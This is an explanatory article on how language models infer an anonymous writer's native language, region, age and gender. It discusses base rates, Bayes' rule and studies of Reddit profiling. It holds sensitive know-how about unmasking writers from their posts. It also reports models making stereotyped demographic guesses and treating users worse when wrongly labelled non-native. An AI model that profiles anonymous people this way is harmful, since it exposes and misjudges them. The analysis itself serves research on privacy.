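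Changing research topics could also explain some of the decline. In *Native Language Identification Across Text Types* (2015), Stehwien and Padó trained a classifier on papers from the same archive and got 85.7% accuracy with seven first languages. Many of its best clues were research interests, such as "suffixes" for Turkish authors and "translation" for Chinese ones. If researchers everywhere have since moved to the same topics, such clues would fade even if nobody's English had changed. However, scores still fell in the rewriting experiment, which kept the topics the same, so style must have mattered too.

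### Essays, forums and papers

A model can also fail because the text differs in kind from its training text. Stehwien and Padó trained a native-language classifier based on words and word pairs on TOEFL11 essays by speakers of seven languages. Chance accuracy was 14.3%. The classifier got 94% on other TOEFL11 essays, 79.5% on ICLE essays, and 57.7% on posts from Lang-8, a website where learners ask native speakers for corrections. On scientific papers it got 49.5%, although these were about eleven times as long as the essays.

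After training on papers, the classifier identified native language in papers with 85.7% accuracy. But papers often lacked the clues that worked for learners' essays, and the clues that worked for papers were largely about research. Removing the names of countries and languages lowered accuracy only slightly, to 84.9%.

Language models seem to transfer better from one source of text to another. Nicholls and Alperin fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on TOEFL11 essays, then tested it on Reddit comments from six groups of writers, which they had joined into longer texts with many nouns hidden. On texts of about 1,200 tokens, the model was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% without fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on Reddit comments in five languages got 93.8% on TOEFL11 essays, slightly more than the 92.0% it got on Reddit, so it cannot have only memorised the habits of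 one website.

Without fine-tuning, the model scored 68.4% on the essays and 48.4% on Reddit for the same five languages, even though the Reddit texts were longer. The missing nouns may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that exam candidates make more recognisable errors, as Nicholls and Alperin suggest.

The researchers also tested whether the model could tell native English speakers from non-native ones, which TOEFL11 does not test. The untuned model was right 50.8% of the time, about the same as a coin toss, and it labeled most writers non-native. After fine-tuning on Reddit, its accuracy rose to 98.7%, but this fell to 87.6% on texts of only 150 tokens and to 75.0% on essays of similar length from another collection. A larger model would probably do better without fine-tuning, but a chatbot's assumption that a writer isn't a native speaker should still be questioned.

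### Fluent writers

Reddit users are often fluent in English, so their writing shows fewer of the traces that reveal a learner's native language. Goldin, Rabinovich and Wintner (2018), in *Native Language Identification with User Generated Content*, trained conventional classifiers to identify 23 native languages, including English, from blocks of 100 sentences. Random guessing would be right 4.35% of the time. They trained the classifiers on Reddit forums about Europe, then tested them on those forums and on the rest of Reddit, always using writers who were not in the training data.

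| Evidence | European forums | Other forums |
|---|---|---|
| Words, letter sequences and spelling | 70.3% | 36.0% |
| Function words, grammar patterns and sentence length | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Which popular forums the user posts in | 74.5% | 73.6% |

The first row relies heavily on content, and its accuracy roughly halved when the topic changed. The second row is closer to pure style. It was less sensitive to topic but never very accurate, even with 100 sentences. The best evidence was where people posted, since many use forums about their own country. A large language model would probably extract more from style than these classifiers could, but fluent writing gives it less to extract.

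Some of the uncertainty in these figures comes from the data. Like Rabinovich and colleagues, who collected the posts, Goldin and colleagues inferred each user's native language from the country the user declared. They checked these inferences using a discussion in which people had been invited to write in their own language. Of 572 users, 84% wrote in the expected language, and the language-detection software caused some of the mismatches.

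Later work on the same data reached higher accuracy but still did worse on short texts. Kramp, Cassani and Emmery (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Big Bird Embeddings*, used a neural network that can read long inputs and got 65.4% outside the European forums. When they shortened the texts from 80% of their length to 40%, accuracy fell by 12 points. Cutting them to 20% lowered it by another 14. At 20%, the average text still had roughly 350 tokens, or perhaps 260 words, about eight times the length of the pharmacy comment.

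### When to lower confidence

AI polishing should lower confidence the most, because it can remove nearly all the evidence and readers usually can't tell when it has happened. They have to allow for the possibility in any recent, smoothly written text. Light editing by a person matters much less, as long as the original phrasing survives.

Fluent text calls for caution even when the writer didn't use AI, because its few mistakes may not come from another language. Goldin and colleagues found that native speakers were more likely than non-native speakers to leave out possessive apostrophes or write "their" for "there". A model that treats every mistake as a trace of another language will misidentify careless native speakers as non-native.

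Cultural references are harder to judge because they often lead to the right answer. Someone who mentions the *Abitur* probably did go to school in Germany. But the reference is evidence about the writer's life, and a model may present it as a finding about grammar. One way to check is to delete the reference and ask again in a new conversation. If the answer changes, the first answer probably depended on the reference, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that the writer was describing their own background.

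The pharmacy comment is unpolished and mentions nothing specific to one country, so its main weakness as evidence is that it is short. If the pharmacist had asked a chatbot to fix the grammar before posting, "related with", "actual manager" and the missing articles would probably have disappeared. A model would then have had little evidence beyond the mentions of a hospital, a river and a tram.

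## How much should base rates change the answer?

A model's guess about native language can be right most of the time on one website and wrong most of the time on another, even if the model reads both equally well. The difference comes from the base rate, which is how common each language is among the people who could have written the text. The base rate matters most when the text contains little evidence, as in the 32-word pharmacy comment.

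Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the base rate with the evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. In this form, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, before anyone looks at the text, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If the hypothesis is that the writer is a native Russian speaker and E is the evidence, the likelihood ratio is

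LR = P(E | Russian) / P(E | not Russian)

The vertical bar means "if". The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the writer is a Russian speaker than if they aren't. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Cuellar explains in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) that a forensic expert should report only the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury should supply the prior odds. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes the same division for evidence about who wrote a text. A chatbot's answer usually combines the ratio and the odds, so its user can't tell how much of it came from the text.

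### One model on two websites

In an invented example, a model answers "Russian" for 85% of texts by native Russian speakers and 2% of texts by everyone else. The likelihood ratio of that answer is 0.85/0.02 = 42.5.

In a test with eleven equally common native languages, the prior odds that a writer is a native Russian speaker are 1 to 10. The posterior odds are 4.25 to 1, so the answer "Russian" is right about 81% of the time. On a forum where 1% of writers are native Russian speakers, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 0.43 to 1, so the same answer is right about 30% of the time.

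Counting people gives the same result. Among 10,000 writers on the forum, 100 are Russian speakers, and the model labels 85 of them correctly. It also mislabels 198 of the other 9,900 as Russian speakers, so only 85 of its 283 "Russian" answers are right. A "Russian" answer raises the chance that the writer is a Russian speaker from 1% to 30%, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

Likelihood ratios vary a lot between languages, even for one model. Some can be calculated from the scores that Utami and Sasano published for research abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Their fine-tuned Qwen model recognised 43 of the 50 Chinese abstracts and labelled 6 of the 350 others Chinese, a likelihood ratio of about 50. It recognised 49 Korean abstracts, missing almost none, but also labelled 57 others Korean, so that ratio is only about 6. If each group wrote 5% of the papers at a conference,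 the label "Chinese" would be right about 72% of the time and "Korean" about 24%.

These ratios also depend on who the other writers are. The 2% in the invented example is an average over everyone who isn't a Russian speaker. If most of the mistakes involve Ukrainians and Bulgarians, the rate will be higher on a forum with many of them and lower on one where most writers are American. So a ratio measured on exam essays is only a rough guide to a forum.

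### Native speakers mistaken for foreigners

TOEFL11 leaves out native English speakers, who are a large group of the writers on many English-language websites. A model could classify every essay in that test correctly and still mistake every American who writes carelessly for a Hindi speaker.

Adding native speakers from elsewhere doesn't fully solve the problem. *Unravelling Interlanguage Facts via Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) trained classifiers to distinguish native speakers' essays from those of learners in TOEFL11, taking each first language separately. Classifiers that used vocabulary features scored about 0.97 or higher out of 1. But the native speakers' essays came from a different collection, so the classifiers may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. Utami and Sasano avoided this by taking all their test abstracts from one archive. Their fine-tuned Qwen model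 failed to recognise 15 of the 50 American abstracts from the oldest period as American, though it may have labelled some of them British rather than foreign.

Nicholls and Alperin's fine-tuned model correctly distinguished native from non-native writers 87.6% of the time on short Reddit texts. If it was equally accurate for both groups, it was about 7 times as likely to label a non-native writer "non-native" as to give a native writer that label (a likelihood ratio of 0.876/0.124).

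The base rate is harder to find. *Detecting English Writing Styles For Non-native Speakers* (2012) reports that about 60,000 users of the English Wikipedia had stated their language skills, and 47% of them were native English speakers. The figure is old, and people who list their languages on a profile probably speak more of them than other users do. If 47% of the writers in question were native speakers, the model's "non-native" label would be right about 89% of the time. On a local forum where 95% of writers were native speakers, it would be right only 27% of the time.

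This mistake can affect how a model treats someone. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 12,000 prompts from 124 people and added a note about whether the writer was a native English speaker. Claude 3 Sonnet correctly answered 88% of native speakers' objective questions when the note was correct, but 63% when it wrongly described them as non-native. With the wrong note, it answered several questions in other languages, such as Spanish or Indonesian. GPT-4o's accuracy was 94% with either note, and both models are now old, so this failure may be rare today.

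### The prosecutor's fallacy

People often ignore the base rate by turning a statement around. "Russian speakers often leave out articles" becomes "this writer leaves out articles, so this is probably a Russian speaker". The first statement is about P(E | Russian) and the second is about P(Russian | E), and the two can be very different.

Lawyers know this mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy, a term Thompson and Schumann introduced in 1987. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) describes the fallacy as widespread among the public, lawyers, jurors and judges.

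Cuellar gives the example of a purse thief in a city of two million people. A witness saw red hair and brown eyes, and 200 residents fit that description. The police charge one of them, who lives near the scene. If the thief was a resident and the description were the only evidence, the defendant would be one of 200 equally good candidates, and the chance of guilt would be 0.5%, even though only one resident in 10,000 would match by chance.

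Cuellar also restates the fallacy in terms of odds. Someone who treats the likelihood ratio as the final odds has assumed prior odds of 1 to 1. In the Russian example, that assumption would turn the likelihood ratio of 42.5 into a 98% chance that the writer is a native Russian speaker. That would be correct only if half of the forum's writers were native Russian speakers.

Explanations based on stylistic cues can lead to the same mistake. In Zhang and Salle's study, GPT-4 linked "related with" to Spanish speakers and missing articles to Chinese speakers, whose language has none. Both explanations address only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the cue is if the guess is correct. Japanese and Korean have no articles either, so missing articles hardly distinguish Chinese speakers from the closest alternatives in that test.

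Even a phrase that is typical of a group may be weak evidence that a writer belongs to it. Suppose "related with" appears in 5% of Spanish speakers' comments and 1% of everyone else's, and that 3% of a forum's writers are Spanish speakers. The phrase is five times as common among Spanish speakers, but a comment that contains it has only a 13% chance of coming from one.

On a large website, a rare combination of traits identifies a writer less precisely than it seems to. Reddit had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). A set of traits that fits one person in 10,000 would fit about 13,000 of those users.

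### Choosing a base rate

The base rate should describe the people who could have written the text. For the pharmacy comment, the world's population is far too broad. People who post in English on that forum are a better starting point, and those who write about hospital work there are better still. The time of posting can also help, because a comment posted when it is the middle of the night in Europe is somewhat more likely to come from another continent. Such background can be more informative than the text, as it was in Goldin and colleagues' study of Reddit.

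Each clue should count only once, though. If someone uses the tram clue to narrow the candidates to people in cities with trams, that clue can't also count as evidence that the writer lives in such a city. The same applies to clues from language. *What is the 'relevant population' in Bayesian forensic inference?* (2014) works through a case where it is uncertain whether a suspect's accent is native. It infers the suspect's group from the prior and the evidence together, instead of assuming the group when choosing the population.

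Sometimes no population is obviously the correct one. Cuellar discusses a murder case in which a zipper pull tab that police found in the defendant's yard matched the victim's jacket. The tab's value as evidence depended on how common such tabs were, but they could be counted across a city or a state, and from one year's production or a decade's. Cuellar had to guess a number to finish the calculation.

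A model's own estimate of a missing base rate may be unreliable. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had models estimate population statistics with 95% intervals. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help, and web search made the already accurate models worse. The make-up of a small forum is probably harder to estimate than those statistics, because few people have measured it.

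When the base rate is unknown, the best option is to calculate the answer under two or three stated assumptions. The table shows these calculations for the invented model, with a likelihood ratio of 42.5.

| Russian speakers among the writers | Chance that "Russian" is right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 91% |

If every plausible base rate leads to the same conclusion, the exact value doesn't matter. If different values lead to different conclusions, it helps to know the break-even point, the base rate at which the answer is as likely to be right as wrong. This is 1/(1 + LR), or about 2.3% here. It is often easier to judge whether more than one writer in 43 on a forum is a Russian speaker than to estimate the exact share.

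### Several traits at once

Models often combine several guesses into one profile. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that an anonymous pharmacist's first language is Polish, a 60% chance that they live in Poland and a 50% chance that they are under 40. If the three traits are independent, the chance that the whole profile is right is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. The profile therefore has a 79% chance of containing at least one mistake, even though each guess is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

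Real traits are rarely independent. Polish speakers are much more likely than other people to live in Poland, so the second probability should be the chance that the writer lives there *if* they speak Polish. If that is 80%, the portrait has a 28% chance of being right (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5). However the traits are related, that chance can't exceed 50%, the probability of the least certain part.

Assuming independence can also make a combination seem less likely than it is. Sally Clark, a British mother, lost two babies and stood trial for murdering them. An expert witness, Roy Meadow, put the chance of one unexplained cot death at 1 in 8,500 and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million. But siblings share genes and a home, so a second death may be much more likely after a first. The figure was also easy to mistake for the chance that Clark was innocent, an error called the prosecutor's fallacy.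 It should have been compared with the chance of two murders in one family, which is also very small. An appeal court overturned Clark's conviction in 2003.

A model should multiply the likelihood ratios for two stylistic cues, such as missing articles and a wrong preposition, only if the cues are independent among speakers of each language. Inexperienced writers tend to make both mistakes, so the second usually adds less evidence than it would by itself.

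Language models estimate the probability of combinations of facts fairly well, though how people ask makes a small difference. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models character sketches and asked how likely single facts and combinations of facts were. One sketch described Tomasz, a keen hiker who keeps a notebook of birds. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that Tomasz both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club.

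Jhang took the probability that models gave each combination and subtracted the probability of its less likely part. In tests of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, this difference averaged 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the models judged the statements in separate conversations than when they judged them together. So it makes sense to ask about the parts and the whole portrait in the same request.

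### Do language models use base rates?

People are bad at this kind of problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where about 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, so only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer. Even doctors often answer 80%. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people did.

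Newer models use base rates well when the question contains all the figures. Jhang gave six model set-ups problems with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. For a test with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-positive rate, the correct answers are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. The models' answers were close to these.

Problems written as stories were harder, at least for models that could not reason before answering. When Jhang put similar figures into prose, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was off by an average of 37.3 percentage points. Across several answer formats that used percentages, 14 of its 32 answers were close to a number from the story, such as the hit rate. A reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, was off by less than half a point on average.

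Asking models to show their working also helps. In a later experiment with four models, Jhang found that writing out the arithmetic cut the average error from 5.05 points to 0.76, while asking for several guesses with weights raised it to 10.51. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that reasoning brought models' probabilities much closer to the correct ones in a game of twenty questions. The strongest current models should therefore be able to do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule.

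Results are more mixed when models have to supply the base rates themselves. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models typically gave the man a 67% to 73% chance of being the doctor. When told that one of the two had performed surgery, they changed their estimates in the right direction.

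However, in at least 99% of trials they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so no base rate can affect the result. When Claude estimated these shares first, it always gave a 100% chance that the person who operated was the doctor, but when it estimated them second, its median was 95%. A model makes the same mistake if it assumes that only Russians would use a particular spelling. Even with no false alarms in 350 texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 1%.

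Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested language models' knowledge of a well-documented base rate, human lifespan. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 guessed the age at which someone of a given sex and current age would die, and gave the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Reasoning models were 53.5% confident on average and right 54.2% of the time, according to US life tables. Chat models were right almost as often, 52.8% of the time, but were 66.5% confident on average. The chat models had a reasonable idea of when people die but underestimated how much lifespans vary.

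When a user pastes in an anonymous comment and gives no other details, the model is in this harder position. It has to work out who posts on the forum, with nothing like a life table to consult. None of these experiments asked models to profile writers, so it is unclear how often the strongest models would consider who posts there without being reminded.

### The prior inside the guess

Models are trained on a huge amount of text and have probably learned how common different kinds of writers are, so their guesses may already include a prior. Applying a base rate afterwards could then count the same information twice.

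The objection does not affect the Russian example, which used only how often the model gives a certain answer. Whatever prior the model has, its influence is already part of the 85% and the 2%. But the objection is right about probabilities that a model states. If a model answers "Polish, 90%", that is already a posterior probability, and multiplying its odds by the forum's prior odds would be a mistake. The correct adjustment replaces the model's prior with the forum's:

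new odds = stated odds × (forum's prior odds / model's prior odds)

Suppose the model says there is a 90% chance that a writer is a native Polish speaker. It started by treating eleven languages as equally likely, but only 2% of the forum's writers are native Polish speakers. The model's stated odds are 9 to 1 and its prior odds were 1 to 10, while the forum's prior odds are 1 to 49. The corrected odds are therefore 9 × 10/49, or about 1.84 to 1, which is a probability of 65%. The answer would stay at 90% if the model had already assumed 2%, and would rise to 95% if it had assumed 1%.

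Users don't know which prior the model used, and there are good reasons not to trust it. Utami and Sasano's untuned models leaned towards "American English" in a balanced test. *MoBayes* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, found that a language model working alone did much worse on rare diseases, and attributed this to how often diseases appear in its training text. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models updated their estimates about biased coins roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that the models' errors came mainly from poor priors.

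Describing the forum and its users in the prompt may not be enough to make a model use the right base rate, since Gupta and colleagues also found that examples of coin flips influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. Users can check by asking about the same text in two new conversations, one stating that Polish speakers make up 2% of the forum and the other stating 20%. The prior odds rise from 1:49 to 1:4, so the model's odds that the writer is a Polish speaker should rise about twelvefold. If they barely change, the model is not using the base rate, and its stated percentage still reflects an unknown prior.

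## How well can models infer region, age and gender?

Given a long history of posts, a language model can often work out where someone lives, roughly how old they are and whether they are a man or a woman, mostly from facts the writer has mentioned. Style alone is much weaker evidence. In the closest thing to a test of style alone, models could roughly tell North American English from other kinds, but were only a little better than chance on gender and barely better on age.

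### Reddit profiles in 2023

Much later work builds on a study by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), *Beyond Memorization*. They sampled 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and read them to label eight attributes. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to infer, and could use a search engine for the two hardest levels. Then they gave the comments to nine models and asked for three ranked guesses at each attribute.

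GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Llama 2 reached 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. The table covers only labels the researchers were at least "quite certain" of.

| Attribute | Profiles with a usable label (of 520) | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
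| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Staab and colleagues inferred the labels from the Reddit users' comments and from the names of the forums, which the models did not see. The users did not provide the labels themselves, so the study tested whether a model could reach a conclusion that a careful human reader had already reached.

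Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels. The researchers found 1,066 usable ones, about a quarter, even though they had picked forums where people were likely to reveal these attributes. For age, 400 of the 520 profiles had no usable label. The 78.3% accuracy figure excludes those 400 people, and GPT-4 would presumably have done much worse on them.

Most of the labels were also easy to find. Before the researchers dropped the uncertain ones, 872 of 1,184 were at the two lowest difficulty levels.

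### Newer results

Staab and colleagues kept the Reddit profiles private because they were sensitive. SynthPAI, a public substitute from 2024, contains more than 7,800 Reddit-like comments written by language models playing invented people.

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a new profiling system on SynthPAI and on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories. The system goes through a person's posts one at a time and extracts details such as jobs, places, money worries and family ties. It links these details in a graph, where each one points back to the post it came from. To infer an attribute, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph and cites the details it used.

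GraphProfiler was right 86.7% of the time on SynthPAI, across the same eight attributes. On PANDORA it was right 84.6% of the time (80.8% for age and 88.5% for sex). The PANDORA labels came from tags that users put beside their own names, and Khan and colleagues removed comments that stated age or sex outright. PANDORA is a better test than the 2023 one because its correct answers did not depend on what a reader could infer.

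The scoring was generous, though. An age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and naming the right country could count as correct even when the label was a city. The system also had a lot of text to work with, since the 208 PANDORA users had written 93,591 comments, or about 450 each.

Khan and colleagues got more accurate results than GraphProfiler's by giving the same model, GPT-4o, each user's whole history and asking for the attributes, much as Staab and colleagues had done. This method scored 88.7% on SynthPAI and 92.1% on PANDORA, although it failed for seven users whose histories were too long. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

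The graph does show how few posts an inference needs. On PANDORA, GraphProfiler typically cited about 3% of a person's posts. From those posts alone, GPT-4o got the attribute right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts by the same person. Random guessing would do better than 7.5% on sex, so GPT-4o must usually have given no usable answer. Pasting in one arbitrary comment is closer to the random-post test than to the test that produced the 84.6%.

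Deleting the revealing posts does not reliably hide a person, because people mention their children, classes and jobs more than once. For 30 PANDORA users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, Khan and colleagues deleted every post the system had cited and ran it again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of random posts instead.

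### How much of this is style?

Suppose a post includes the phrase "now that I'm in Year 9". Pupils in Year 9 are about 13 to 15, so we can infer the writer's approximate age. The phrase also narrows the region, because it is common in England and Australia but not in the United States, where pupils are in "eighth grade" or "ninth grade". Inferring the same teenager's age and region is much harder from a post about a film in which the only clues are spelling and phrasing.

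GraphProfiler works almost entirely from facts like the school year, because spelling and word order mostly disappear when it builds the graph. On the 143 PANDORA users for whom every method gave an answer, GraphProfiler was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 94.8% for GPT-4o reading the full text. Style may explain some of that gap, but the graph also leaves out many facts.

To remove the facts, Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through commercial anonymisation software, which replaced places, names, organisations, dates, ages and other numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The next table shows the results by difficulty for the five attributes the software was meant to hide: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

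| Difficulty for human readers | Labels | Original text | Anonymised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

On the original text, GPT-4 did better at level 4 than at level 3. Staab and colleagues explain that level 4 often required looking up a detail, such as a local drink, while level 3 required more reasoning. Level 4 is easy for a model that learned such details in training.

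Anonymisation reduced accuracy most at level 1, where people had often stated the answer directly. Staab and colleagues conclude that anonymisation is less effective on harder cases. That holds for the first three levels, but at level 5 the drop was one answer out of 13.

The anonymised text still contained factual clues to location as well as the writer's style. In one of the study's examples, someone complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, a city known for this manoeuvre. The comment names no place, so the software would have nothing to remove. The 55% for location therefore reflects slang and phrasing as well as facts that hint at a place without naming it, in unknown proportions.

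Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger drop in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, but it is even less informative about style. They cut the accuracy of open-weight models from around 50% to below 5% by rewording the most revealing parts of each text and adding a string of characters optimised to make the model begin its reply with a refusal. The models may therefore have refused to answer even when the text still contained plenty of clues.

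The podcast study by Tsaprazlis and colleagues comes closer to isolating style. They asked models whether two passages had the same speaker, and also whether two speakers had the same sex, age group or accent. The models saw about 200 words from one speaker and 20 utterances from the other. Software transcribed the speech, so the models could not use the speakers' own spelling or punctuation. When both speakers came from the same episode, the topic did not help much either. The table gives error rates, where 0.5 is chance and lower is better.

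| Shared trait | GPT-5-mini, different episodes | GPT-5-mini, same episode | Llama 3.3 70B, different episodes | Llama 3.3 70B, same episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent | 0.268 | 0.350 | 0.320 | 0.332 |
| Sex | 0.377 | 0.437 | 0.420 | 0.422 |
| Age group | 0.459 | 0.496 | 0.481 | 0.542 |

The models had some success with accent, a little with sex and almost none with age. These results may overstate how much style reveals, since two people on the same podcast can still give clues through what they say, such as mentioning a husband or a home town.

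The age result may be too pessimistic. The labels came from software that guessed the speakers' traits from their voices. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues had people listen to 50 recordings for each trait, the majority agreed with the software on 98% for sex and 88% for accent but only 64% for age. Wrong labels lower a model's score even when its answers are right. Comparing two speakers is also a different task from describing one. Still, these results don't support a chatbot's claim that it can tell a writer's age from their phrasing.

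### Region and dialect

Forensic linguists inferred writers' regions long before language models existed. In an American kidnapping case, the writer of the ransom note asked for the money to be left in a "trash kan" on the "devil strip". The linguist Roger Shuy recognised "devil strip" as a term that people around Akron, Ohio, use for the grass between the pavement and the road. He also suspected that the writer was educated and faking the bad spelling, because they had spelled harder words correctly. One of the suspects was an educated man from Akron.

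A phrase like "devil strip" has an enormous likelihood ratio, because it is common in one small area and nearly unknown elsewhere. Most texts contain nothing like it. The usual clues separate much larger groups:

- Spellings such as "colour" and "realise" suggest that a writer isn't American. But people also spell this way in Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, and so do many Europeans who learned British English at school.
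- Vocabulary can narrow the area. "Wee" for "small" suggests Scotland or Northern Ireland, although New Zealanders say it too.
- Dialect grammar can be more specific still. "The car needs washed" is normal in Scotland and Northern Ireland, but also in parts of Pennsylvania and Ohio. "Might could" suggests the American South.

Even a writer's dialect grammar can be consistent with regions on two continents. Spelling clues are also easily lost, since a spellchecker set to American English will change "colour" to "color".

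*Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics* (2024) calls this work regional or geolinguistic profiling, and notes that experts still often do authorship profiling by hand. The result then depends on which dialects the expert knows. In CREST's *Forensic authorship analysis*, an article for people who work in security, Roemling and Grieve describe a more systematic method. It maps where people on social media use each word in the text, then combines the maps into one, giving more weight to words with a stronger regional pattern. Many weak clues can then add up to a location, even if the text has no distinctive regional term like "devil strip".

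Language models may be able to do something similar without a map, but the evidence is limited. The podcast study only separated North American accents from all others, and more than three quarters of its speakers had North American accents. Utami and Sasano's classifiers mistook most of the recent British abstracts for American ones. Staab and colleagues' figure of 86% for location is much more impressive, but it includes people who named their city. So it can be reasonable to infer from style that a writer is probably not American, but identifying their city usually requires a fact in the text or a very local word.

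"Region" is also ambiguous. It can mean where a writer grew up, where they live now or which variety of English they use, and these often differ for someone who has moved or who learned English at school. In the pharmacy comment, "tram" and "23:30" both suggest somewhere other than the United States, where "streetcar" and "11:30 pm" are more common. But if the pharmacist learned English in a Polish classroom, "tram" may reflect the textbook more than the city. It is fair to guess "probably Europe" but not "Kraków", because many European cities have trams and a river.

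### Guesses without evidence

Models often infer traits from text that contains hardly any evidence of them. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 ordinary questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They had removed any question with a name, a pronoun or a cultural reference that might reveal who was asking. The models had to infer the person's gender, race, income and education, and whether they lived in a city, choosing between two options for each.

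GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. GPT-4.1 Mini apparently named a gender for 210 of the 212 questions and chose male for 157 of them. Across the models, the typical imagined person was a white, well-off, well-educated man in a city. In the cruise example, the model chose a woman instead, on the grounds that women plan their holidays in advance.

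The rates were near 100% partly because the models were following their instructions, which told them to choose the best options and did not offer "Unknown". In a second version, Panda and colleagues offered "Unknown" and told the models not to rely on stereotypes. Guesses about gender and race then almost disappeared, although some models still inferred a high level of education. But a user who asks "Is this writer a man or a woman?" gives much the same instruction as the first version did.

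Panda and colleagues count every guess as a mistake, which seems too strict. Most people in many countries live in towns and cities, so "urban" is often the best guess for a stranger. But that answer is only a base rate, and the model presents it as an inference from the question. Asking again won't expose this, because the same defaults appeared in repeated runs and at settings that make a model's answers more random.

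The guesses may also affect ordinary replies. Panda and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 Mini's normal answers with its answers for a man and for a woman. When it had guessed that the person was a man, its normal answer was closer in meaning to the man's version than to the woman's (an average distance of 0.93 against 0.96). The effect is small, but the user would have no way of noticing it.

Models still fall back on default guesses when given song lyrics, which contain more evidence than a question about cruises. Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2026) collected 10,808 songs by 2,973 solo singers for *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling*. They translated the non-English lyrics into English, then asked small and medium-sized open-weight models for each singer's gender and ethnicity, which they grouped into six world regions. The best model, Mistral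 Small with 24 billion parameters, got gender right 76% of the time and region 44% of the time, compared with 50% and about 17% by chance.

Translation removes most traces of dialect, so for the translated songs the models had to rely almost entirely on content. The labels are also imperfect because they describe the singer, who may not have written the lyrics.

Most of the models answered "North America" too often, even when every region had the same number of songs. DeepSeek's smallest model was biased towards Asia instead. It linked a song by the South African singer Miriam Makeba to African American history, then answered "Asia".

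To measure this unevenness, Lafargue and colleagues defined a score called recall divergence:

RD = (1/K) × Σ |Rₖ − R̄| / R̄

Here K is the number of regions, Rₖ is the share of songs from region k that the model recognises, and R̄ is the average of those shares. A model that recognises every region equally well scores 0.

A hypothetical model labels 100 songs from each of six regions. It gets 90 of the North American songs right but only 30 from each of the other five regions, and it labels the remaining 350 songs from those five regions North American. Its accuracy is 40%, more than twice chance, and its recall divergence is 0.42. But because it defaults to North America, it uses that label 440 times and is right only 90 times, or 20%, which is hardly better than picking a region at random. Its other 160 labels are right 150 times, or 94%.

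### When the real author is missing

Demographic traits can also influence who is blamed for writing a text. *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media* (Wyss and Overdorf, 2025) studied this with a simple statistical classifier, not a language model. The researchers collected comments by Reddit users who displayed their gender, generation or native language beside their usernames. They trained the classifier on about 5,000 words of each user's older comments. The classifier then assigned newer comments, each at least 128 words long, to one of 4, 8 or 16 candidate authors.

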